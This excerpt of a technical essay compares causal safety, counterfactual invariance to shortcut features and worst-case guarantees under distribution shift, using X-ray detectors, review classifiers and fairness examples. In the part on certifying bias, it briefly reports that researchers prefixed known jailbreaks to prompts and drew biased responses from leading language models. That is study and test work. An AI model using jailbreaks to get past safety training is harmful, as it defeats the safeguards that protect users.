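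The broken thermometer fails in the same way as the rock. Something other than the temperature produced the reading, so alternatives with a different temperature are relevant, however hard the helper works to prevent them. Roger's belief about MI6 should also fail if the model includes the possibility that the brains exist, because Novak would have told the same lie either way.

For the party, Vandenburgh uses a variable P for the plan to hold it at Andy's house. The plan causes both Judy's testimony, T, and the actual location, L, and each link has its own trigger and inhibitor:

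- T = (P and not U′ₜ) or Uₜ
- L = (P and not U′ₗ) or Uₗ

Moving the party would have set U′ₗ to 1. Andy did not move it, and hosts rarely move a party after announcing where it is, so the definition does not count this error and the guest's belief is causally safe. The near miss does not change this, because one case hardly affects how often parties move. The belief based on the atomic clock is also causally safe, because isotopes hardly ever stop clocks. Anyone who agrees with Pritchard that the guest does not know where the party is will regard this as a defect, since causal safety does not account for a danger peculiar to one case, however close it came to happening.

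### An X-ray detector with two triggers

We can apply the definition to a classifier, using invented numbers. A detector gives a positive output, R = 1, if it finds an opacity in the lungs or a layout mark, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. D is 1 if the patient has the disease, U is 1 if the image carries the mark, and U′ is 1 if the disease would leave no visible opacity. The equation has the same form as the one for the sheep:

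R = (D and not U′) or U.

Suppose that one patient in five has the disease, that it leaves no opacity in one case in ten, and that the mark appears on a share m of images regardless of disease. Then 18 per cent of unmarked images produce a positive output, and the probability that a positive output comes from a marked image is

Pr(U = 1 | R = 1) = m / (m + 0.18(1 − m)).

Suppose a patient has the disease and a visible opacity, so the positive output is correct, and π is 5 per cent. A user who sees only the output concludes that the patient is ill.

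| Mark on this image? | Images with the mark | Chance that a positive output comes from a marked image | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 1 in 200 | 2.7% | causally safe |
| no | 1 in 10 | 38% | unsafe |
| yes | 1 in 200 | 2.7% | unsafe |

If the mark is rare and absent from the image, we can ignore it, and only the disease could have produced the output. If the mark is absent but common, we also have to consider the case where a healthy patient's image carries it, so the prediction is unsafe even though the detector responded to a real opacity. If the mark is present, its rarity no longer makes the prediction safe. The opacity would have produced the same output without the mark, but with the mark, the output would have been positive whether or not the patient was ill.

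That last verdict may seem too strict, since someone looking straight at a sheep surely knows that there is a sheep, even with a sheep-shaped rock beside it. Yet the equation treats this belief as unsafe. Vandenburgh answers a related objection, in which a person sees a sheep while somebody behind them imitates a bleat. He gives sight and hearing separate variables with separate errors. The false bleat breaks the link through hearing but not the link through sight, so the belief is safe. The same reasoning could help a detector that reported opacities and marks separately. If the detector gives only a single positive output, the user has one link to the disease, and the mark breaks it.

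Causal safety also identifies a shortcut that never leads to a mistake. In the Covid training data, the image source always matched the disease. If we treat the source's layout as a trigger, every positive case contains it, so alternatives with the trigger are relevant. The disease is exogenous, so these alternatives include a healthy patient whose image has the same layout, even though the data contain no such patient. The definition uses the probability of each error by itself, not the probability of the whole alternative.

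### Why good odds are not enough

Vandenburgh's model of the Blue Bus case contains a single variable, B, which is 1 if the company's bus caused the crash. The company's 80 per cent market share has no causal link to the crash, so there is no error to ignore, and B = 0 remains a relevant alternative. This would be true even if the company ran 99.9 per cent of the buses. The nearby-worlds definition is less dependable here, because a belief based on market share alone would count as safe if no other company had a bus near the crash. The Blue Bus company would then be responsible in every nearby world.

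A lottery with N tickets works similarly. The outcome depends on the player's number and the winning number, with error variables for a rigged or cancelled draw. The odds are 1 in N for every number, whichever one is drawn. Because the winning number is exogenous, the alternative in which the player wins is relevant however large N is. A newspaper report is different because the draw causes the report, and a misprint is an error in that link. A belief based on the newspaper can therefore be causally safe even if misprints are as common as wins. A model that answers "no disease" for every patient fails like the lottery player because nothing about the patient affects its output.

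Vandenburgh extends this contrast to an eyewitness who is about 80 per cent accurate, and holds that such a witness's testimony can give us knowledge that the Blue Bus company was responsible. But if a fifth of such testimony is false, something other than the fact triggers at least a fifth of it, so the threshold π would have to be 20 per cent or more. With a threshold that high, a mark could trigger almost a fifth of a detector's positive outputs without making its predictions on unmarked images unsafe.

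The causal link between evidence and fact can also be too weak to make a belief safe. In an example from Lara Buchak, someone has stolen a phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men commit nine in ten such thefts. Being a man may have some causal influence on stealing, but Vandenburgh argues that it works through personal and social circumstances, which often have other causes, such as poverty or family problems. Those other causes are triggers and are common among thieves, so a woman who steals for one of these reasons is a relevant alternative. The belief that Jake did it is therefore unsafe, even if he did. The same argument applies to other predictions based on group membership, where a strong correlation can accompany a weak cause.

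Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, argues against the nearby-worlds definition with the Intergalactic Lottery, whose result could not easily have been different. The winning number has one digit for every planet in a federation, and each planet spends nearly five thousand years choosing its digit. One planet, for example, lets fungus grow over huge platforms until a patch happens to look like a numeral. Annie believes from the odds that her ticket has lost, and she is right, because her number differs from the winning one in every digit. She could have won only if every planet's history had been different. Her belief is therefore safe, but like any other ticket holder, she does not know that she has lost.

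Ochoa argues that we cannot solve this by counting more distant worlds as nearby. Annie also knows that her ticket is in a drawer, and a world where her boyfriend has swapped it for a copy is far closer than one where she wins. A limit wide enough to include her win would therefore take away her knowledge of where the ticket is. Considering other beliefs that Annie might have formed in the same way is not enough either. Ochoa supposes that people inherit their tickets, so that Annie could not easily have had the winning number. Defenders might then appeal to the winner's beliefs instead, so Ochoa adds that the winner inherited an inability to reason as Annie does.

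None of this affects causal safety. The winning number is exogenous, so the alternative in which Annie wins is relevant however far it is from the actual world. Modelling the fungus in detail would not change the verdict, since it would only add exogenous variables that she can learn nothing about from the odds. Ochoa's argument is explicitly about overall similarity between worlds, and allows that a more restricted notion might escape it if someone could specify one. Ochoa also warns more broadly that it is risky to define knowledge in terms of what is possible. That warning would apply to causal safety too, but the Intergalactic Lottery does not support it there.

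### What the verdict depends on

Causal safety avoids measuring the distance between worlds, but someone still has to decide what goes into the model. In the lottery case, the result depends on what we call an error. If we described a win as an improbable error in a process that normally produces losing tickets, the definition would exclude it, and the player's belief would be safe. Vandenburgh can reply that an error has to interrupt a causal link between the evidence and the fact, and that the player's evidence, the odds, has no such link to the draw.

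We can model the hospital watermark discussed by Bellamy and colleagues as a trigger that competes with the disease, or as a step in a causal chain that runs from the disease through the hospital to the output. Under the second causal model, if the hospital admits few patients without Covid, a detector that reads only the watermark makes causally safe predictions. Both causal models can accurately describe the same hospital. Causal safety therefore requires an intact link from the disease to the output, but does not require that link to pass through the patient's lungs.

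The verdict also depends on how finely we divide the errors, because the threshold applies to each one separately. In Vandenburgh's example, fifty people say they will come to a party, and each has a 10 per cent chance of staying away. If 10 per cent is low enough to ignore, the belief that all fifty will come can be causally safe, even though the chance that they all come is about half a per cent if they decide independently. Similarly, a detector might respond to many layout marks that are each rare enough to ignore but together trigger a large share of its positive outputs.

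Whether a belief is causally safe also depends on which population we take the probabilities from. In Goldman's barn case, fake barns are rare in the world but common in the area where the man is driving. Vandenburgh prefers local frequencies, so the man's belief is unsafe even though a real barn caused it. This separates causal safety from Goldman's earlier causal theory of knowledge, which requires only that the belief have the right causal connection to the fact. Vandenburgh acknowledges experiments in which many people say that the man knows, and he does not consider the use of local frequencies essential to his account.

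"Local" can refer to different populations, and the choice can change whether a prediction is safe. Suppose a hospital has ten equally busy X-ray machines, one of which puts the mark on every image while the other nine never do. Across the hospital, 38 per cent of positive outputs come from marked images, so a correct positive on an image from one of the nine is unsafe. If we consider only the machine that took the image, the share is zero and the prediction is safe. If we consider all images worldwide, and one in a thousand has the mark, the share is about 0.6 per cent and the prediction is again safe.

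Vandenburgh faces this problem in a variant of a case by Christoph Kelp. An enemy always sets a man's clock to 8:22, except that when it really is 8:22, he is too lazy to do so about one time in a hundred. Vandenburgh accepts that the man seems to know the time on those rare occasions. To get this result, he uses the low frequency of tampering among clocks in the area rather than the 99 per cent chance that the enemy tampers with this one. He argues that causal models describe general relationships, not individual situations. That is less convincing for medical equipment, since a hospital deciding whether to trust one machine's images would want to know about that machine.

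Vandenburgh also considers a reversed version of Pritchard's case, in which the helper measures the temperature with another instrument and sets the thermometer's display to match. If the helper belongs in the model, the temperature causes the display through the helper, and the owner's belief is causally safe even though the owner has no idea how the thermometer works. Vandenburgh suggests two ways to avoid this result. The model could describe how thermometers work in general, which would make the helper an error. Or it could include the helper's intentions as an exogenous variable, so that an alternative in which the helper has other plans becomes relevant.

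Neither suggestion transfers easily to classifiers. Thermometers share a few familiar designs, but two networks that do the same job may use different features, so there may be no general mechanism to put in the causal model. The appeal to intentions would also count against newspaper reports, which depend on what editors intend, yet Vandenburgh wants beliefs based on newspapers to be safe. For example, a technician might examine every X-ray and stamp those that show disease, while the detector responds only to the stamp. The detector's correct positive outputs are causally safe if the technician is part of the causal model, but unsafe if the stamp counts as an error. The detector's accuracy doesn't determine which causal model to use, because it is the same in both as long as the technician keeps stamping.

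## Counterfactual invariance to a shortcut feature

Causal safety requires a model of everything that could produce an output, whereas counterfactual invariance requires only that the output not depend on one particular feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the condition to analyze stress tests, in which testers change something irrelevant in a model's input and see whether the output changes. For example, software that rates restaurant reviews is using the wrong features if its rating changes when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

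Let Z be the shortcut feature and X(z) the counterfactual input for Z = z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases that together have probability zero. Here f is the trained model, and no longer the equation that generates an image. A Covid detector whose answer would change with the image source for even one patient in a hundred fails the condition, so invariance is the absence of output reliance. Neither harm nor error appears in the definition, which means that invariance is not itself a kind of safety, in the engineering sense or the epistemological one.

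*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) compares this definition with a weaker, distributional one, which requires only that changing Z leave the probability of each output the same among cases that match on some chosen variables. Under the weaker definition, changing the source could turn some results from positive to negative, as long as it turned equally many from negative to positive. The two definitions coincide if the chosen variables include the model's whole input, because the input determines the output.

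### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts according to their causal relations with the label Y and the shortcut Z. Z has no effect on the unaffected part. The irrelevant part depends on Z but has no causal link to Y. The shared part depends on Z and has a causal link to Y. In the invented Covid X-rays, the opacity belongs to the unaffected part, shoulder height belongs to the irrelevant part, and the shared part is empty. Only these causal relations matter, so nobody has to list everything an image or text contains.

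An invariant model can use only information from the unaffected part, except that in principle it may also use a quantity that Z changes if the change does not alter its output. For instance, if Z adds 2 to a number, the output of a model that checks only whether the number is odd will not change. Fawkes and Evans prove that such exceptions almost never occur when all the variables are discrete.

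Invariance implies different things about the data depending on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Veitch and colleagues illustrate both cases with reviews.

In causal prediction, the input affects the label. For example, an online shop wants to use the text of a product review (X) to predict whether customers will vote the review helpful (Y). Customers read the text before voting, so the text is a cause of the votes. The shortcut is the reviewer's sentiment (Z), and a model that relies on it may change its prediction when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". The unaffected part of the text could include the review's topic. The shared part could include its length, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write more, and a longer review may be more helpful.

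In anti-causal prediction, the label affects the input. An example is predicting how many stars a reviewer gave a film from the text of the review, because the reviewer's opinion of the film shaped the text. The shortcut is the film's genre. A model that relies on it may change its prediction when the review mentions "Hugh Grant", known for romances, instead of "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor. The Covid detector is also anti-causal, because the disease causes the opacity in the image.

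In both examples, the shortcut can be associated with the label through a common cause (confounding) or through selection. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and also more generous with helpfulness votes, positive reviews will tend to have more votes. Selection can create an association if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach this number but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the data will then have unusually high ratings.

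### What invariance looks like in data

A dataset contains only one version of each review or X-ray, so nobody can check the definition directly from data. But invariance has statistical consequences, which Veitch and colleagues call its signature. An invariant model uses only the part of the input that Z does not affect, so if that part is independent of Z, the model's output must be too.

In the star-rating example, the unaffected part might include general words of praise. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, praise will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies, so an invariant model's output will correlate with genre. But this correlation arises only through the rating, so among five-star reviews, praise should be equally common in every genre. For anti-causal prediction, the signature of invariance is therefore that f(X) is independent of Z *given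 Y*.

For helpfulness votes with confounding, sentiment and the part of the text it doesn't affect are both correlated with the votes but independent of each other. The signature of counterfactual invariance is therefore that f(X) is unconditionally independent of Z. Looking only at helpful reviews would make sentiment and the unaffected part of the text dependent. For example, a review that was voted helpful despite a negative tone probably had a popular topic.

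Selection changes the signature for causal prediction back to independence given Y. When votes and sentiment together determine which reviews enter the dataset, selection links the unaffected part of the text to the sentiment through the votes. The signature holds only if the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the text adds no information about Y once the unaffected part and Z are known.

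The anti-causal signature appears in the Covid example if we make the sources overlap. Suppose 90 per cent of the images in the online collection and 10 per cent of the hospital's show Covid patients, and the earlier figures for opacities and shoulders still hold. The table gives the share of images that each detector labels "Covid", first for the online collection and then for the hospital.

| Detector | All images | Covid patients | Healthy patients |
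|---|---|---|---|
| opacity | 72% / 8% | 80% / 80% | 0% / 0% |
| high shoulders | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% |
| always answers "Covid" | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The opacity detector is invariant to the source, yet it answers "Covid" nine times as often for the online collection because more of those patients have Covid. Among patients with the same disease status, it answers "Covid" at the same rate for both sources. A test for unconditional independence between answer and source would reject this detector and accept the one that always gives the same answer.

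All these derivations assume that the unaffected part has no other connection with Z. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the two may share a cause, and that enforcing the signature then discards more information than necessary. Their own book-review example probably has this problem, because the type of product influences sentiment and votes as well as the topic of the text, which sentiment does not affect.

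### Training penalties and stress tests

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective to push a model towards invariance. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The marginal penalty is the distance between the model's output distributions for Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty measures this distance separately for each label and adds the results. The marginal penalty is appropriate for confounded causal data, and the conditional penalty for anti-causal data.

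They tested both penalties on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, using the language model BERT. In one experiment they created an artificial shortcut by attaching a meaningless suffix to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyyy" in others. They then selected reviews so that the suffix predicted whether the rating was high or low. Because they had added the suffixes themselves, they could swap them to get an exact counterfactual input for every review. The task is anti-causal prediction, since reviewers write the text to explain their rating. With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4 per cent of the predicted labels. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent, and its good results were accompanied by very low accuracy on ordinary reviews.

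Another experiment used sentiment as the shortcut, with star rating as a proxy. The causal task was to predict helpfulness. Veitch and colleagues set a separate vote threshold for each sentiment, so that 30 per cent of positive reviews and 70 per cent of negative ones counted as helpful. The anti-causal task was to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing". For the stress test, they replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the matching penalty made the model's predicted probabilities less sensitive to this change. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than with no penalty.

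Choosing the wrong causal direction may therefore make a model worse, and the direction is often debatable. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a writer may have a label in mind while writing, which makes the text an effect of the label. But in the same dataset, an annotator may also read the text and then assign the label, which makes the text a cause of the label.

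The penalties also need data in which the shortcut and the label do not always match. In the original Covid training data they always matched, so the conditional penalty would have nothing to compare, and the marginal penalty would discourage the model from detecting Covid at all.

### Independence without invariance

A model can satisfy the right signature perfectly and still fail to be invariant. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the signature as the closest one can hope to get to invariance from observational data. Fawkes and Evans show how large the gap between satisfying the signature and being invariant can be.

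In their example, Z and a second variable U are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The output Ŷ is the exclusive-or of the two, Ŷ = Z ⊕ U, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| Z | U | Output | Output if Z had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1 half the time whether Z is 0 or 1, so the output and Z are independent. Yet changing Z changes the output in every case, so the probability that Ŷ(0) = Ŷ(1) is zero. The example also separates the two definitions of invariance. It satisfies the distributional version when the output is independent of the chosen respects, because each output has probability one half whatever the value of Z.

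A Covid detector could pass both the marginal and the conditional test even though its answer depends on the source for every patient. Suppose that half of all images are dark, regardless of source or disease, and that the detector answers "Covid" if an image has either the online collection's layout or a dark exposure, but not both. It then answers "Covid" for half the images from each source, among both Covid and healthy patients.

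Eisenstein's work contains a counterpart in language. If reviews say equally often that a dish was delicious, wasn't delicious, was disappointing, or wasn't disappointing, then "wasn't" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, and so does "delicious". Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it.

Fawkes and Evans then ask whether independence tells us anything about *how often* the output would change. With a binary Z and a binary output, there are only four ways in which a case can respond to Z. The output may always be 0, always be 1, copy Z, or be the opposite of Z. Suppose the data show that half of the outputs are 1 for each value of Z. Let q be the share of cases whose output is always 0. The shares must then be as follows:

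- always 0: q
- always 1: q
- copies Z: ½ − q
- opposite of Z: ½ − q

The output stays the same in a share 2q of cases, where q can be anything from 0 to ½, and every value of q produces exactly the same data. At q = 0 the model is the exclusive-or and the output always changes, while at q = ½ it never does. So independence puts no bound on the share of cases in which the output stays the same. Fawkes and Evans prove that adding further independences does not help, and that the result also holds for non-constant models with a binary output. A better penalty for enforcing independence cannot provide a bound either. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) presents one that, under certain conditions, is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, but it would also be zero for the exclusive-or detector.

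They also prove that among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, so, roughly, a model picked at random would almost certainly not be invariant. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because exact invariance is a strict standard. In the example, it holds at only one value of q, and a model fails it even if its output changes in only one case in a million. Developers also do not pick models at random. A network gains no accuracy by combining a suffix with an unrelated feature as the exclusive-or does, which is probably why Veitch and colleagues' penalties reduced sensitivity in practice.

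Unlike independence, accuracy can limit how often changing the shortcut changes a detector's answer. If the shortcut has no effect on the true label, then whenever changing it changes a yes-or-no answer, one of the two answers must be wrong. The share of cases in which the answer changes therefore cannot exceed the sum of the error rates under the two values of Z, for the same mix of sick and healthy patients. A detector that is wrong for 10 per cent of patients under each source could change its answer for at most 20 per cent of them, and would reach that limit if the two sources led to errors on entirely different patients. The exclusive-or detector is wrong half the time, so its limit is 100 per cent. We can estimate these error rates only from data in which both sources include sick and healthy patients who are otherwise comparable.

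### The dispute about fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance to Z is a fairness condition. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Fawkes and Evans show that this definition is equivalent to counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues add that the two signatures are familiar fairness conditions. Independence of the output from Z is demographic parity, under which a bank would approve loans at the same rate for men and women. Independence given Y is equalized odds, under which the bank would approve loans at the same rate for men and women who would repay, and at the same rate for men and women who would not. The causal structure determines which of the two conditions follows from counterfactual fairness.

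Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the converse also holds, because a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They concluded that demographic parity, the simpler condition, is basically equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied with a counterexample in which an algorithm receives people's test scores and ranks each person by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the ranks have the same distribution in each, so the algorithm satisfies demographic parity.

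Whether the ranking is counterfactually fair depends on what each person's score would have been in the other group. Someone two standard deviations above average might have been equally far above average there, in which case their rank would not change. But if the two scores are uncorrelated, their rank could have been anything. Everybody has only one of the two scores, so no data can reveal the correlation, even if we could randomly assign people to groups. If we assume that the same background factors fix both scores, demographic parity does imply counterfactual fairness in this example, but Silva's point is that this conclusion depends entirely on that assumption.

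Some stress tests are still informative despite Silva's argument. In the Amazon experiment, the testers knew exactly how the suffix entered the text, so they could produce both versions of a review and compare the outputs. Nobody can produce the CV that a woman would have had as a man, because her sex may have influenced her schooling and career. Replacing "she" with "he" in her CV shows whether a model reacts to the pronoun, but not whether it would have treated her differently had she been a man.

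### Invariant and wrong

The definition of invariance does not refer to the true label, so a model can be invariant but useless. For example, a detector that answers "Covid" for every patient is invariant to the image source and to every other feature. None of its correct answers is safe in the epistemological sense, because it would have given the same answer if the patient had been healthy.

Training for invariance can produce a model that ignores its input. Veitch and colleagues applied the conditional penalty to a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether they contradict each other. The shortcut was negation, because contradictory sentences in the dataset often contain words like "not". A moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every input,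 and its accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero.

A model can also make safe predictions without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues describe a case in which the input is 1 only if both Y and Z are 1. To illustrate, suppose a scan shows a spot only if the patient has a disease (Y) and the hospital has a sensitive scanner (Z). An invariant model must ignore the spot, because the spot would disappear on a less sensitive scanner. If the scan contains no other information, the model must make the same prediction for every patient. A detector that reports disease whenever it finds the spot is always correct when it reports disease, so its positive predictions are safe even though its output depends on the scanner. It would miss the disease on a less sensitive scanner, but that does not make its original prediction unsafe.

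Invariance helps with safety when a model's output also depends on the target feature. For example, if the earlier X-ray detector with two triggers became invariant to the layout mark, only the disease could produce a positive output. All its positive predictions would be causally safe, including those on marked images. But this holds only if nothing besides the disease and the mark could trigger the detector. A model that is invariant to shoulder height may still depend on the letters that indicate left and right, and a stress test of shoulder height would not detect this dependence.

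### Learning and certifying invariance since 2025

More recent tests of invariance training have been less encouraging than the Amazon experiments. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study text classifiers that use a document's source as a shortcut. In one example, a model detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, one of which deliberately collected notes with many such mentions. They trained models on data in which the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the ratio for testing.

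Across three datasets, ordinary training achieved an average accuracy of 0.57 on the worst-performing combination of label and source, and a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy achieved 0.58. Discarding training examples until label and source were unrelated achieved 0.65, the best result of all the methods Tan and colleagues compared. Most of the more complex methods for learning invariant features gave small and inconsistent improvements. The study measured accuracy, not invariance, but a model that had stopped using the source should have been more accurate under the reversal. Tan and colleagues also doubt that text can always be separated into features that indicate the label and features that indicate the source.

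The definition needs changing for models that write text, because two good answers seldom use the same words. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) require that a language model's advice, assumptions and tone have roughly the same distribution for two prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They built 2,582 such pairs and sorted them by whether the difference should affect the answer. A request for cooking instructions should get equivalent answers, a request for notable female filmmakers should get a different answer from its counterpart, and for some requests either approach is acceptable. Sorting the pairs makes explicit a judgement that the mathematical definition leaves implicit by treating Z as irrelevant.

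Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model only on conversations that never mention people, and described the resulting model as "invariant and unhelpful". They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scores its answers. The answers improved, but they also came to differ more between groups. The reward model scored identical answers higher if the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This preference does no harm by itself, because the training method compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored an answer higher when it was paired with the prompt it had been written for, and so rewarded the language model for tailoring its answers to race and gender.

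The most successful remedy that Demir and colleagues tried compares the two sets of answers under a single prompt. It swaps the demographic words in one set so that all the answers appear to be about the same person, then penalises any difference between the average scores. This gave the best results for open-ended answers and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. As with the other remedies, the differences still grew, but more slowly, and no version regained the original model's invariance.

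Another approach is to measure invariance with a statistical guarantee. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, draw random sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They use a bias detector to decide whether a language model's responses to each set differ in a biased way. From the share of unbiased sets, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the model responds without bias to a new set from the same distribution. If all of 50 sampled sets were unbiased, for example, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 93 to 100 per cent. The method can bound how often responses change because it produces every version of each prompt. Fawkes and Evans showed that independence alone cannot give such a bound.

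The guarantee covers only the chosen distribution of prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues put random strings or known jailbreaks (phrases designed to bypass a model's safety training) before fixed questions. Some of these prefixes easily drew biased responses from leading models. A certificate for one kind of prefix gives no assurance about another. Each certificate also describes average behaviour, so a model with a good one may still fail badly on a few prompts.

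The result depends equally on the bias detector. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, includes a similar specification and detects bias with an existing classifier that rates how favourably a text portrays people. If such a classifier misses a difference in the advice itself, the certificate will miss it too. Demir and colleagues found that tests that allow only fixed answers can also miss bias. One of their training methods, which made the model's choice of the next word similar for both prompts, did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In longer answers, however, the model still inserted phrases about race or gender, and its two responses became less similar as they went on.

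## Guarantees under distribution shift

A certificate for a language model covers one distribution of prompts, but users can seldom say in advance which distribution a model will face. Research on distribution shift therefore looks for guarantees that cover many distributions at once. In this research, a model is safe over a family of distributions if its error stays below a stated limit on every member of the family. Let ℓ(Y, f(X)) measure how bad the prediction f(X) is when the true label is Y, and let E_Q be the average over cases from the distribution Q. A model is safe over the family 𝒬 with limit ε if

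max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the model's worst-case risk. This kind of safety is close to the engineering one, since Varshney's "uncertainty" includes not knowing which distribution patients will come from. It differs from safety in epistemology because it limits only the share of wrong predictions in each population, so a particular correct prediction could still easily have been wrong.

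### Why the family has to come first

We can construct a family of distributions by starting from a causal model of the training data, allowing interventions on some of its equations, and including every distribution that results. In the Covid example, let γ be the share of patients whose image source matches their disease status, where Covid patients match the online collection and healthy patients match the hospital. In the training data, γ is 1. If we keep half of the patients ill and let γ vary, the three detectors from the first example have the following worst-case error rates.

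| Family of distributions | High shoulders | An opacity | Either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ between 0.9 and 1 | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| γ between 0 and 1 | 95% | 10% | 57% |
| γ between 0 and 1, opacities in 40 to 80% of Covid patients | 95% | 30% | 76% |

If the source nearly always matches the disease, the detector that accepts either sign is the safest of the three, even though it uses a shortcut. If the match can break down completely, the opacity detector is the safest. But its limit of 10 per cent no longer holds if patients start having X-rays earlier in the infection, when fewer of them have visible opacities. So "safe under distribution shift" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the shifts. No guarantee can cover every conceivable distribution, because one of them gives each image the opposite label.

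### When causes are the best worst-case choice

The theorem behind causal prediction, which Nastl and Hardt state before testing it, covers every distribution that results from setting the features to arbitrary values while leaving the label's own equation unchanged. Over this family of distributions, a model built on all the label's direct causes has the lowest worst-case risk.

A small example shows why, and also why the size of the interventions matters. Suppose that the severity of a disease, Y, depends on a patient's exposure, C, and that an instrument gives a reading, M, of the severity:

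- Y = C + U₁
- M = Y + U₂ + a

The error terms U₁ and U₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a is the instrument's calibration offset, which is 0 in training. A model predicts severity as (1 − b)C + bM, so b is the weight it gives to the effect. Its mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b²(1 + a²).

In training, the best weight is b = ½, which gives an error of 0.5, while a model that uses only the cause (b = 0) has an error of 1. At another hospital with offset a, the first model's error is 0.5 + a²/4, which exceeds 1 once a is larger than about 1.4 and grows without limit as a increases. The causal model's error is still 1, whatever the offset.

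If we know only that the offset is at most A in either direction, the weight with the lowest worst-case error is b = 1/(2 + A²). This weight is 1/2 when A is 0 and 1/6 when A is 2, and it approaches zero as A grows. Ignoring the effect is therefore optimal only if the offset could be arbitrarily large. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was strong.

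The theorem is of little use for X-rays, which show hardly any causes of disease. A guarantee for an X-ray detector has to allow the detector to use some effects of disease but not others.

### Causally compatible shifts

Veitch and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for models that are counterfactually invariant to a shortcut Z. They call two distributions causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph, each label is equally common in both, and they differ only in the distribution of a confounder or in how cases were selected. For example, the link between genre and star rating may differ between two sets of film reviews, but the reviewer's opinion must shape the text in both. A dataset of only frequently reviewed films can be compatible with one of all films.

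The frequency of the label has to stay the same because it affects the best prediction even when there is no shortcut. In the Covid example, a patient without an opacity has a one in six chance of being ill if half of all patients are ill. If nine in ten patients are ill, the chance rises to 64 per cent, and the best answer for the same image changes from "no Covid" to "Covid".

The main theorem concerns the invariant model with the lowest risk in training, where risk is squared error or cross-entropy (a standard penalty for confident wrong answers). Under any of three conditions, this model is also the best invariant model on every causally compatible distribution:

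- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, the association between Z and the label comes only from selection, and it is purely spurious.
- The input causes the label, the association comes only from confounding and is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label is simply added to that of the input.

The last condition rules out interactions. Suppose book buyers find a review helpful if it discusses the plot, while clothing buyers want to know about sizes. The relation between a review's topic and its helpfulness then depends on the mix of products, so a model trained mostly on clothing reviews cannot learn what makes a book review helpful.

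When the label causes the input, the proof takes only a few steps. Let W be the part of the input that Z does not affect, such as the opacity. An invariant model can use only W, and by Bayes' theorem

P(Y | W) = P(W | Y) P(Y) / P(W).

Compatible distributions have the same P(Y) by definition. They also have the same P(W | Y), because the opacity is independent of the confounder and the selection given whether the patient is ill. W and Y therefore have the same joint distribution throughout the family, so the best prediction from W is always the same, and an invariant model's error rate in training is also its worst-case error rate. This is why the opacity detector's error rate stays at 10 per cent for every value of γ.

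A model can have this constant error rate without being invariant. Its output only needs to be independent of the shortcut given the label, provided the training data contain every combination of shortcut and label. The exclusive-or detector is not invariant but meets this condition, so it is wrong exactly half the time in every compatible population.

### Why the best invariant model may not be the safest

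The theorem compares invariant models only with each other. Veitch and colleagues prove that a model that isn't invariant can have a lower worst-case risk. Their example works like the spot that appears on a scan only when a patient is ill and the scanner is sensitive. If half of the patients are ill, the best invariant model gives every patient a ½ probability of disease. A model that predicts disease with certainty when it finds a spot, and ½ otherwise, does equally well on patients without a spot and better on those with one, so no compatible shift can make it do worse than the invariant model.

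The invariant model has the lowest worst-case risk if the association is purely spurious and the training data have overlap, meaning that every value of the shortcut occurs with more than one label. A rival model that gains from the shortcut must do better than the invariant model on certain combinations of shortcut and label. With overlap, we can select a new population in which the same shortcut values occur with other labels, and there the rival does worse. The original Covid data have no overlap, because every image from the online collection shows a Covid patient. No selection from those data could produce an image of a healthy patient with the same layout.

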